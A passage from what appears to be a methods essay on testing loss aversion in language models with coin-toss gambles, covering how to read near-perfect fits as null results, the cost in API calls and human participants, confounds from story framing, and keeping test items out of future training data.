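Marks and Vollberg don't interpret λ when their fitted formula predicts at least 98% of a model's choices, because so few inconsistent answers barely constrain it. This precaution is sensible for the fitted coefficient, but it applies to two very different cases. If a model refuses every toss, the test has failed to measure λ. The researcher should then raise the gains until the model starts to accept, and if it still refuses to risk $1 for $1,000, report a refusal to gamble. But if a model refuses every even bet and accepts every toss whose gain is at least 11% larger than the loss, λ must lie between 1 and about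 1.11 (for α up to 1), which is a clear null result even though every answer is predictable.

Such null results may become common. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token gamble, GPT-4.1 switched to the sure amount at 7.57 tokens, GPT-5.1 at 9.29 and GPT-5.6 at 9.49, which the researchers treat as perfect risk neutrality. A model that calculates expected value in every item may still weigh losses differently when the odds aren't stated, so the null result would apply only to gambles with stated odds.

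### Costs and objections

Testing 90 gambles with two defaults, two answer orders, two sets of labels and 50 wordings takes 36,000 calls per model. This is affordable for many models. Marks and Vollberg paid roughly $70 for their two studies, which needed about 61,000 calls, judging by their trial counts. Models that write out long reasoning would cost more. The human comparison is the larger expense, since 36,000 answers at 40 per person would take 900 people, though a smaller sample could cover the main conditions.

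A more serious objection is that so much control may remove what gives losses their meaning. People lose money they had plans for, whereas a bare coin toss with randomised labels resembles an exam question, which a model may answer by calculation. Putting the bet in a story restores the context but adds other possible explanations for the model's choice. Lin describes a study by Gui and Toubia (2023) in which changing a product's price from $5 to $8 also changed what the model inferred about competitors' prices and other circumstances, and its simulated demand at first rose with the price. Likewise, a model may infer that a bakery risking $1,000 is richer than one risking $10.

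Telling the model that only the price had been varied restored a plausible demand curve. In a test of loss aversion, though, such an explanation would nearly tell the model which experiment it is in, and the blind condition is designed to avoid that. The researcher could use both bare tosses and stories, and add the explanation in a separate condition. If λ is above 1.2 only in the stories, the claim should be limited to them, and the researcher would have to check whether details such as the bakery's apparent wealth explain the result.

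Other researchers need the exact prompts and raw replies to check the work, but later models may train on them once they are online. One compromise is to publish the program that generates the items and the items already used, but keep a fresh set private until the next model has answered it. A model could still learn the general form of the test from the program, so each new round would also need stories that the program had not produced before.
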